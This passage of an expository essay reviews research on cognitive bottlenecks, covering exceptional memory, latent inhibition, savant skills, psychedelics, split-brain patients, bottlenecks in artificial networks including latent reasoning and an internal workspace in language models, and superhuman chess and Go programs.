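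These people don't seem to take in more than others do. In one study that Talbot and colleagues review, they remembered a day from the previous week no better than a comparison group did, but they did better on days a month, a year or ten years back. They were also no better at remembering stories an experimenter told them, and three of the five studies that tested their working memory with strings of digits found it average. The limit on how much they take in therefore seems to be normal, while memories of their own lives fade unusually slowly.

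Most people with HSAM have normal intelligence, and they scored about the same as others on tests of creative and critical thinking. So remembering a lot of personal detail doesn't generally cause the trouble with abstraction that Luria saw in S. HSAM does often come with obsessive symptoms, though at least two people with it had none. In a group of 30, the average score on a questionnaire about these symptoms was indistinguishable from that of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The obsessiveness may help cause the memory, perhaps because people keep going over their past, or the memory may cause the obsessiveness.

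Even this kind of memory is not a recording. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 others several tasks known to produce false memories:

- In a word task, people studied 20 lists of 15 related words. For example, a list might contain "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep". People with HSAM later "recognised" an average of 14.1 of the 20 missing words, and the others 14.2.
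- In a misinformation task, people watched slideshows of two crimes and then read accounts containing six false details. People with HSAM later chose an average of 2.65 of these details as what they had seen, compared with 1.92 for the others.
- In a questionnaire that referred to footage of United flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001, 20% of people with HSAM and 29% of the others said they had seen it. No such footage exists.

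Twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. But the main question was whether an exceptional memory makes anyone immune to false memories, and in this study it clearly did not. National Geographic quotes Patihis saying that the small sample would have mattered more if one group had shown no false memories. People with HSAM also recognised more of the words they had really seen (77% against 65%), so a memory can keep more detail than usual and still fill gaps from the general meaning.

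### Noticing what others have learned to ignore

*Latent inhibition* is the tendency to be slow to learn that something matters after finding that it doesn't. In a typical test, people hear nonsense syllables with occasional bursts of noise and count how often one of the syllables occurs. Later, yellow discs appear on a screen along with the noise, and people have to work out which sound predicts them. Most people who heard the noise earlier take longer than people who didn't, because they have learned to ignore it. Those who still work it out quickly have low latent inhibition, which researchers have also found in people in the acute phase of schizophrenia.

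Carson, Peterson and Higgins (2003), in *Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals*, tested whether a looser filter might also help original thinking. The sample was 182 Harvard students, according to Harvard Gazette's *The links between creativity, intelligence, and mental illness*. Across two studies, students with high creative achievement had lower latent inhibition, with an effect size of r = 0.31, or about 10% of the variation. *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences* reports that the most eminent achievers, a small subgroup, were seven times more likely to have reduced latent inhibition.

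Carson proposes that a weaker filter gives people more material to combine, but that they need a good working memory and flexible thinking to handle it. Without these, in her account, the same trait makes disordered thinking more likely. Her Harvard sample can't establish this, because it contained almost no one without high ability. The students also reported their own achievements, and years of creative work may have made them less inclined to ignore things.

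Later results are mixed. *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* (2025) found that people with weaker latent inhibition were better at thinking of unusual uses for ordinary objects, a standard test of divergent thinking. But Zabelina, Saporta and Beeman (2015), in *Flexible or leaky attention in creative people*, concluded that people with creative achievements in life may have "leaky" attention, whereas divergent thinkers have selective but flexible attention. *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?* found that more creative people had stronger cognitive inhibition, the opposite of what a simple loose-filter theory predicts. Kaufman (2009), in *Faith in Intuition Is Associated With Decreased Latent Inhibition*, found that high-achieving adolescents with lower latent inhibition relied more on intuition based on feelings, but that latent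 inhibition was unrelated to how much they favoured rational thinking. The study did not measure creativity.

Low latent inhibition probably has a modest link with creative achievement among able people, but "loose filter" may cover several different traits. The test also measures how soon a person learns one association. Someone with low latent inhibition may notice the noise because a wider bottleneck lets them take in more overall, or because they attend to the noise at the expense of something else.

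### Savants and magnetic pulses

A savant has a serious disability, often autism, and an exceptional skill, such as drawing from memory or naming the weekday of any date. In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Allan Snyder argues that everyone's brain contains the detailed information behind such skills, but that people can normally access only the finished interpretation, while savants can access earlier stages of processing. When drawing a horse, people usually draw their idea of a horse, while a savant might draw the lines and shading that the eye detects.

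Snyder tried to produce the same access in ordinary people with repetitive magnetic pulses, which temporarily reduce activity in a small part of the cortex. He aimed at the left anterior temporal lobe, which helps to process meaning and is damaged in some people whose artistic skills emerge during dementia. The samples were very small:

- In 2003, four of 11 men changed their drawing style after stimulation, and some of the four also got better at proofreading.
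- In 2004, Robyn Young and colleagues tested a wider range of skills and reported improvements in five of 17 people.
- In 2006, Snyder's team asked 12 people to guess how many dots had flashed on a screen. Ten guessed more accurately just after stimulation, and eight of those ten got worse again as the effect faded.

The 2006 result is the most persuasive, since practice alone would not make people worse an hour later. But changes in drawing style don't amount to savant skill, and none of the volunteers came close to that. Magnetic pulses also click and tap on the scalp, so convincing sham stimulation is difficult.

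In a related 2011 experiment, Richard Chi and Snyder used weak electric currents to reduce activity in the left anterior temporal lobe and increase it on the right. They tested 60 people on matchstick puzzles that required a new approach. About 60% of those who received this stimulation solved the hardest type, compared with 20% after sham stimulation. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference amounts to about eight people. *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, a 2018 review, describes the proposed explanation as a loss of the top-down control that normally favours routine solutions. In 2025, *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)* still presents disinhibition as a hypothesis about savant skills acquired after brain injury.

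If Snyder is right, the filter discards some information that would be useful for tasks such as copying or counting. Discarding it still makes sense for someone who needs to recognize the shape as a horse. Practice may also explain much of what savants can do, because many spend years on one narrow subject.

### Psychedelics and the reducing valve

After taking mescaline in 1953, the novelist Aldous Huxley compared the brain to a "reducing valve" that lets through only what a person needs to survive. The psychiatrist Franz Vollenweider and the neuroscientist Mark Geyer later developed a similar theory. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex, and they proposed that LSD and psilocybin weaken the circuits that restrict this relay, so more information reaches the cortex than it can organise.

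Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019), in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, put the change at higher levels of the brain. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". In their model, the brain constantly predicts its input and combines each prediction with the incoming signal, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. As an invented example, suppose that a brain expects a wall to be still, but a noisy signal from the eyes suggests that it is moving at 10 millimetres per second. If the expectation has nine times the weight of the signal, the estimate is

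(9 × 0 + 1 × 10) ÷ 10 = 1 millimetre per second,

which is too slow to notice. If a drug reduces the two weights to equality, the estimate rises to 5, and the wall seems to breathe. The input is the same in both cases. The drug only changes how much influence it has, so a mind could have relaxed beliefs without having a wider bottleneck.

The two models are compatible, and the imaging evidence partly supports both. In 2019 Katrin Preller and colleagues found that LSD increased the influence of the thalamus on the posterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. The thalamic model predicts this increase, but they did not find it in every area they examined. *Prefrontal contributions to the stability and variability of thought and conscious experience* cites several studies in which psychedelics reduced the flow of signals from higher to lower levels. *Uncovering Psychedelics*,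 a review from January 2025, calls the evidence for REBUS preliminary. Another review, *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, counts REBUS as one of three prominent models.

There is less research on beliefs themselves. In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) gave 11 healthy people 1 milligram of psilocybin and, four weeks later, 25 milligrams. Participants became less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves after the larger dose but not the smaller one. This fits the model, but the sample is tiny, and most people can tell the two doses apart.

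Relaxed beliefs don't necessarily make perception more accurate. *Computational spirits*, from June 2026, uses REBUS to help explain why many people who take the psychedelic DMT meet beings that seem to have minds of their own. These people experience something that isn't there, which would be strange if the drug only opened a valve that let in more of the world.

#### Is it a "higher" state?

*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity* (2017) reported the first evidence that might support calling the psychedelic state higher. The researchers measured how varied brain activity was, roughly by how poorly a recording of it compresses. A repeating signal such as 01010101 compresses to a short rule, while a random one hardly compresses. Earlier research had found low diversity under anaesthesia and high diversity in waking rest. The 2017 study found that diversity was higher still under LSD,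 psilocybin and ketamine. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* cites a later study in which this kind of diversity tracked the intensity of people's experience on psilocybin.

A more diverse signal doesn't necessarily show more of the world. Television static, for example, is a more diverse signal than a film. Tim Bayne and Olivia Carter asked in 2018 whether the psychedelic state is a "higher" state of consciousness, and argued against comparing it with ordinary waking on a single scale. Some capacities may increase while others decline. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* describes a related view, that an overall state of consciousness consists of the capacities available in it.

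Tests of attention and memory support Bayne and Carter's argument. In 2005 Carter and colleagues asked eight people to follow several moving dots among identical ones. Psilocybin made them worse at this but didn't affect their memory for locations. In 2020 Thomas Pokorny and colleagues tested 25 people and found that LSD impaired working memory and the ability to switch between rules. People on these drugs often describe colours, music and emotions as far more intense than usual, so their experience may become richer while they become less able to control what they do with it.

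This greater intensity counts somewhat against the view that filtering causes experience. But people on psychedelics still have one body and one stream of speech, and choose one response at a time, so the drugs don't test what happens without the final bottleneck. In *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) doubt that these drugs can explain how first-person experience arises at all, but think they can help show how particular experiences relate to brain function and behaviour.

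### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives signals mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak.

Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues began testing patients whose corpus callosum had been cut in the early 1960s. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A patient sees "hot" on the left of a screen and "dog" on the right. When asked what they saw, the patient says "dog", because the speaking left hemisphere received only that word. When asked to use their left hand to draw what they saw, they draw a fire. Neither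 hemisphere combines the words into "hotdog".

Patients who had this surgery also gained a little. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when its items were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains did not speed up. In 1996 Elizabeth Franz and colleagues found that split-brain patients could draw a different shape with each hand at once without the usual interference. Visual attention and shape planning can therefore each run in two separate streams once the connection is cut.

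The bottleneck for choosing a response seems to survive split-brain surgery. In 1994 Pashler, Luck and colleagues gave split-brain patients two tasks in quick succession, one for each hemisphere and the hand it controls. The second response was still delayed, as it is in other people. If the hemispheres were deciding fully independently, there should have been no delay. The delay probably depends on a stage below the cortex that the surgery leaves intact, which fits Wolfram's guess that structures in the lower part of the brain settle on one action.

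#### One mind or two

Tononi concluded in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that each hemisphere has its own experience after the corpus callosum is cut, because on his theory the cut replaces one large integrated system with two smaller ones. But patients behave much as other people do in everyday life and don't report sharing their head with anyone. Sometimes one hand interferes with the other, for example by reaching for clothes that the patient doesn't want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, patients experience this as a misbehaving limb and not as another person. These reports come from the hemisphere that can speak, so they are weak evidence about whether the other one has experiences.

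In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account with results from two patients. Both could report the presence and location of an item anywhere in the visual field, whether they answered in words or with either hand. But they could not compare two items on opposite sides. Pinto concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto and colleagues reported that one patient failed to combine the two sides automatically and did not notice the failure, but could combine them deliberately.

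Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga objected that one hemisphere can signal to the other through the body. If the right hemisphere sees something and moves the eyes towards it, the left can detect the movement and report the location. This *cross-cueing* carries simple facts more easily than complex ones, so it would explain why the patients could locate items but not compare them. Other routes include connections below the cortex and each hemisphere's partial control of the hand on its own side.

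In *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), researchers from both sides of the debate, including Pinto and Volz, agreed that the evidence could not settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two, and suggested that the answer might lie in between. In 2026, *Hemispheric disparity theory* proposed that patients have two overlapping experiences that only seem to be one.

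#### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it intact at the back. They compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that required both.

| Task requiring both hemispheres | BT | Patients with complete cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5; 0 of 3 |
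| Feel a touch on one hand, show the place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8; 4 of 30; 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5; 0 of 1; 1 of 5 |

BT showed no disconnection on any test. The researchers had expected him to combine only what he saw, because his surviving fibres mainly link visual areas. TJ, a woman with a complete cut, could use her left hand to point to exactly where someone had touched it. But when she held an object in that hand, she said she felt nothing.

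The numbers are small, and some of the labels depend on a single trial. A person guessing among five objects would get at least three of five right about 6% of the time and at least four right less than 1% of the time, so three counted as a failure and BT's four counted as a success. BT was also tested about six years after his operation, while the others were tested between six months and three years after theirs, so his brain had longer to adapt. An earlier patient with a similar remnant, tested within six months of surgery, did show some disconnection.

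Even so, the contrast on the touch task is hard to attribute to chance. After enough time, a very thin connection seems to let two hemispheres behave as one. This is some evidence against the idea that a unified mind needs a broad exchange of information between its parts, though BT's unified behaviour does not prove that his experience is unified.

### Losing a filter and growing up without one

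All of these brains evolved, and most of them developed, with the usual filtering and connections. The parts that receive filtered information normally handle a few selected items at a time. If extra information disrupts them, as it may under LSD, the disruption shows how they respond to an unfamiliar load. An engineer building a mind without the filter could design those parts differently. The impairments and small gains in these cases are therefore equally weak evidence about whether such a mind would succeed.

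Many people born without a corpus callosum have difficulty with complex reasoning and social situations, but they usually lack the striking disconnection of split-brain patients. In 2014 Fernanda Tovar-Moll and colleagues found unusual bundles of fibres joining the hemispheres of people born without a callosum. These people could feel an object with one hand and then recognise it by touch with the other. Other routes had apparently formed as their brains developed, whereas TJ's brain had relied on its callosum for 49 years before surgeons cut it.

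## Artificial networks built with and without a bottleneck

Engineers can train two artificial networks, one with a bottleneck and one without, keep almost everything else the same, and compare what they learn. Surgery and drugs, by contrast, alter brains that have already learned to work with their filters. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between a network's simple units until it gives the right outputs. The bottleneck may be a set of units that several tasks share, a small shared store of information, a limited number of training examples, or the words in which a language model writes out its reasoning.

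### Why two tasks interfere

People are slow to name the ink colour when the word GREEN appears in red, because they have practised reading far more than naming colours. They couldn't say "red" and "green" at once anyway, since both need the voice. But saying the ink colour aloud and pressing a key for the word use different inputs and different muscles, so nothing in the body rules out doing them together.

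A network can still fail at this pair of tasks if it has one set of units for colour concepts, which both ink and words can activate and which drives both the voice and the hand. When the ink activates "red" and the word activates "green", the voice and the hand receive the same mixture, and nothing in it marks which concept belongs to which task. If the voice and the hand have separate sets of concept units, the ink can activate one set and the word the other, and both responses are correct.

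The separate sets take more learning. A "mapping" is what the network has to learn to translate one format into another, such as ink colours into concepts. With five kinds of input and five kinds of output, one shared set needs 5 + 5 = 10 mappings to cover all 25 tasks, but it can do only one task at a time. Five separate sets, one for each output, need 5 × (5 + 1) = 30 mappings and can do five tasks at once.

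Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have studied this trade-off with simulations and mathematics. Their 2017 work, as described in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), showed that sharing speeds up learning in networks that perform simple artificial tasks, but limits how many tasks the networks can do at once. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), by Giovanni Petri, Musslick, Cohen and others, adds that the problem gets worse in deeper networks, where signals can interfere in more layers. In the version published in *Nature Physics* in 2021, the expected number of simultaneous tasks grows more slowly than the network does. This fits Wolfram's view that more neurons alone would not give a mind several threads.

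The trade-off may also explain why Zheng and Meister found no convincing central resource for which tasks compete. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes the *multiple-resource hypothesis*, in which tasks compete for whatever local units they share. Under this hypothesis, running one task at a time prevents interference. The same network can still combine many clues at once if they all serve one task, such as recognising a face. A brain could therefore be highly parallel in perception but choose responses one at a time.

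Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the environment, as *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* points out. As an invented example, suppose that a shared design takes 100 seconds to learn and then completes one task per second, while a separate design takes 1,000 seconds to learn and then completes two per second. After 1,900 seconds, each has completed 1,800 tasks, so sharing is better over shorter periods and separation over longer ones. It would make sense for a brain to separate only the tasks that recur often, which fits Garner and Dux's results on training.

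The early simulations used shallow networks, but *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* found the same trade-off in deep ones. The theory explains why people might choose one response at a time, but not why they manage only about 10 bits per second.

Engineers can also avoid the trade-off in a way evolution cannot, by copying a trained network and giving each copy one of the tasks. The two copies work in parallel without further learning, though they need twice the hardware. This is a difference of degree, because it only adds copies of the same system.

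### Competing for a small store

Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a limited workspace into artificial networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). Each network consists of specialist modules with their own internal states. At every step, the modules compete to write to a store with a few slots. The store then sends its contents to all the modules, which update their states. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each element can take information directly from many others.

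In one test, a network must determine whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle, which depends on the positions of all three. The networks with a store generally did better than ordinary transformers on tasks like this. Goyal and colleagues concluded that limited capacity helps modules specialise and coordinate.

The comparison changes two things, because the modules gain both a shared memory and a limit on what they can write to it. A test of the limit alone can keep the shared memory but let every module write to it. Goyal and colleagues included such versions, and the networks with restricted writing did better on some tasks. A small shared memory suits these tasks because they depend on relations among a few objects, but it would not suit a task such as copying a picture exactly, where every detail matters.

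In 2025 Hugo Chateau-Laurent and Rufin VanRullen trained a controller to pass information between modules through a workspace. To add 3 and 4, the controller could load 3, send it through an "add one" module four times and then output 7. This system had fewer adjustable numbers than the standard networks they compared it with, but it was better at sums missing from its training. The workspace bottleneck seems to have favoured a general procedure over a table of memorised answers. However, the designers had supplied much of that procedure by including a module for adding one.

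### Languages learned from half the words

A shortage of examples can also favour general rules. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) showed this with human volunteers. The experiment began with an invented language that had a random word for each of 27 moving pictures, made by combining three shapes, three colours and three motions. A volunteer studied the words for about half the pictures and then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language that the next volunteer studied, and this continued through a chain of ten people.

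In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn mainly by losing words, until one word covered many pictures. In the second, the researchers removed duplicate words from what each learner saw, so the languages could no longer simplify this way and became structured instead. In one language, the beginning of a word came to show the colour and the ending the motion, although no volunteer had planned this.

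Such a language survives because a learner can work out words they have not seen. If each word combines a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion, nine parts cover all 27 pictures. The words for 14 randomly chosen pictures include every part at least once about 99.9% of the time, so a learner who notices the pattern can name the other 13 pictures. They could not do this if the 27 words were unrelated.

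The computer models in Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), *Iterated Learning*, support this explanation. If simulated learners see the whole language, they can memorise it, and languages without structure persist. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) found that structure also accumulates when people recall meaningless sequences, a task in which the limit was on memory.

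New learners may not be essential. In 2015 Kirby and colleagues found that this kind of structure developed in chains of new learners but not in pairs of people who kept using a language with each other. In 2019, however, Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari reported that it did develop in groups of four with no new members, as the number of things they had to describe grew. Having to express a growing number of meanings can apparently create a similar pressure.

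These experiments show how languages adapt to limited learners, not that the limits make learners better. A person with perfect memory who saw all 27 random words would have learned them easily.

#### Does a small memory help the learner?

Jeffrey Elman made this stronger claim in 1993. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. Some sentences contained clauses, as in "boys who chase the dog run", where the final verb has to agree with a noun several words back. The network failed when it received the full language from the start, but it succeeded if it began with simple sentences, or if Elman at first erased its memory every three or four words and then gradually let it remember more. He suggested that children's limited memory may likewise help them learn language.

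Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tested the idea in 1999 and found no support for it. In their simulations, networks that received the full language from the start did at least as well as those that started small. The advantage of starting with the full language was larger when the sentences followed realistic constraints on meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its connections started with very small random strengths. A network without a bottleneck can therefore fail because of its training, so its failure alone does not show that a bottleneck is useful.

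### Reasoning without words

Many language models solve problems by writing a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in words, before they answer. To write each token, the model has to reduce its internal state to one choice from its vocabulary. In the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019), this state consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could carry 12,288 bits, whereas a choice among the model's 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits. As with the cones of the eye, 12,288 bits is a capacity, and the state probably contains much less useful information.

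Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this reduction from the intermediate steps. Their method, Coconut, feeds GPT-2's internal state straight back in as the next input and returns to words for the answer. They first trained the model to reason in words, then replaced the first step of the reasoning with these internal states, then the first two steps, and so on.

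They tested it on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles. In ProsQA, the harder of the two logic sets, the model must find a path through invented statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", many of which lead to dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
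| Answering directly | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same gradual training, with blank pauses instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same gradual training, with no extra steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored 19.5 percentage points higher than reasoning in words, using about 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. On GSM8k, it scored almost nine points lower.

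Hao and colleagues attribute the gain to a different way of searching. One puzzle had four possible first steps from the starting point, "Alex". When they made the model switch to words after one thought, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step. They infer that the internal state can hold several paths at once and drop the bad ones later. This resembles *breadth-first search*, which examines every option at one level before going deeper. A model that writes in words tends to commit to one path and may get stuck.

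Hanlin Zhu and colleagues supported this idea mathematically in 2025. They proved that a transformer with two layers can work out whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, using D wordless steps, where D is the greatest number of links in any shortest path. For comparable transformers that write one token at a time, the best known result needed on the order of n² steps for n points. With 100 points and a D of 6, that is 6 steps compared with roughly 10,000. They also analysed how training could lead a model to combine paths in this way.

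The experiment's controls make it doubtful that this explains the gain on ProsQA. The model kept 18 of the 19.5 points when it had the same gradual training but no extra steps, and so no thoughts to feed back. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training. The probabilities for "lempus" and the alternatives are also weak evidence of parallel search, because every language model calculates probabilities for many tokens before it picks one. The thoughts mattered more on GSM8k, where Coconut beat blank pauses by 10 points but still did worse than reasoning in words.

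Coconut also learned its wordless reasoning from reasoning in words. Without the gradual training, it did no better than a model that answered directly. This somewhat supports Lawrence's argument that a machine might not develop useful abstractions unless a narrow channel forces it to, though a better training method might remove the need for words.

In February 2025, Zhenyi Shen and colleagues found that GPT-2 did about as well on GSM8k with CODI, another wordless method, as it did when reasoning in words. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model so that its internal states at certain steps match those of a teacher that reasons in words. Its success shows that a model can compress a verbal method, but not that freedom from words leads to a new one. The 2026 paper studies Coconut and CODI in models of up to about four billion parameters, so even this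 later evidence comes from small models.

Both methods let the model pass more information from one step to the next, but they keep a single sequence of thoughts because each thought depends on the one before it.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Large language models may develop something like a bottleneck by themselves. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented evidence for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

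A model has an internal state for each token of its text, and successive layers update it. Gurnee's team wanted to find the parts of this state that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a tiny change to the state h at one layer would affect the final state at the same token or a later one, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

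J = average of (change in final h ÷ change in h at this layer)

Because h is a long list of numbers, J is a table that links every number in one state to every number in the other. Combined with the model's usual way of turning final states into words, J gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, a pattern of change that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The average picks out what the model is able to say in many contexts, rather than what it happens to say in one. The researchers call the states that combine a small number of these directions the *J-space*.

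#### Swapping a spider for an ant

The sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders, but the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 sentences with a hidden intermediate step. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% of the swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept.

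Many operations can use the same concept. Replacing France with China made the model give China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely appeared in the lens, so the model may represent some concepts in ways the lens misses.

Some processing bypasses the J-space. With "French" swapped in for "Spanish" in its J-space, a model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

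The team also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. This hardly affected simple classification or judgements of grammar, but the strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. Written words can apparently partly replace the internal store, which may be one reason why GPT-2 did worse on GSM8k when Coconut removed those words.

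#### How narrow is it?

About 25 directions are active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's state. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" may all reflect one topic. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

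These figures may be too low, because the lens can only find concepts that have a one-token name. Most of the model's activity bypasses the J-space, so it is not a bottleneck that all information has to pass through. Unlike people, the model can access its earlier internal states through attention, so it doesn't have to keep everything it needs in a small store.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated the core findings on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B, suggests why such a store might develop. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, he argues that if many circuits produce and use a concept, it is efficient for them all to represent it the same way. For the same reason, the shared colour units in Musslick's trade-off reduce the amount of learning needed. Those units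 also cause interference, and there are signs of interference in the language model too. In the same collection, Dehaene and Naccache note that the model does moderately worse at arithmetic when it also has to keep another concept active.

#### What the findings say about experience

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space contains information that the model can report and reason with. This is a claim about access, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also do not claim that the model has the full architecture of a global workspace. They found no clearly separate modules, and information moves only forwards through the layers while the model computes a token.

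In one experiment, removing J-space contents while the model described its own stream of consciousness made its language detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the model described another person's feelings. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, and the change in language doesn't show that the model had experiences of its own.

The invited commentators disagree about what the results imply. Dehaene and Naccache still expect the question of experience to dissolve, although they stress that the model has no body or lasting memory of events. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but remain very uncertain about experience. They also think the case for a workspace is incomplete, because the model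 might have many separate representations it can report but no common mechanism that joins them into a single stream.

### A new method or less work

Learners most clearly changed their method when a limit was added during learning. Volunteers who saw only half of a language produced words with reusable parts, and a controller that had to work through a narrow memory store learned to add by repeated steps. But the limit was not always necessary, since Rohde and Plaut's networks learned their grammar without starting small.

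Removing a limit has mostly changed how much work a system does or how long it takes. A network with separate colour units performs the same translations as one with shared units, but simultaneously. Coconut is the best candidate for a new method, because breadth-first search differs from following one path. However, a model that writes in words could also search breadth-first by listing every option and crossing out the dead ends. With four options at each of three steps, it would have to list up to 84 items (4 + 16 + 64). Wordless thoughts might save most of that writing, but both versions would find the same path. The control results also leave unclear how much Coconut relied on such a search, if at all.

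The experiments on Claude cannot settle the matter, since Gurnee's team removed the contents of the workspace but did not enlarge it. Testing a larger workspace probably requires training a model with one from the start, because a model that loses a bottleneck only after training may keep the methods that the bottleneck helped it learn.

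## AI systems that exceed human performance

Computers have beaten the best humans at particular tasks for decades, so human ability is not the upper limit on those tasks. It is harder to tell which of Bostrom's categories their advantage falls under: speed, many systems working together, or quality.

### Chess and Go

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It won mostly because of its speed. Human experts had helped write its rules for judging positions, and it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. A person examining one position per second without sleep would need more than 1,100 years to get through that many.

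Go has far more possible moves than chess, so this approach never produced a strong Go program. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. It had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or one for every 2,500 that Deep Blue examined, yet it played much better. Its advantage must therefore have come from better judgement about which positions to examine and how good they were.

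It is hard to tell how much of AlphaZero's advantage over people comes from judgement and how much from speed, because it examines 80,000 chess positions per second and no person can. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that chose chess moves without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games, but was not clearly better than the best humans. Superhuman chess probably still depends on both judgement and speed.

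### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's judgement might include concepts that people can't grasp, which would be an example of the cognitive closure McGinn described. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the human range, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

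The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in AlphaZero's internal state that goes with a particular plan. They kept only concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It was teachable if another AI system without the concept could learn it from examples and then do better at a related task.

Each grandmaster first chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

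| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters found 13 of 52 correct moves before training and 24 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's position so much that, in one line of play, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster found none of the four moves based on this concept before training and two afterwards.

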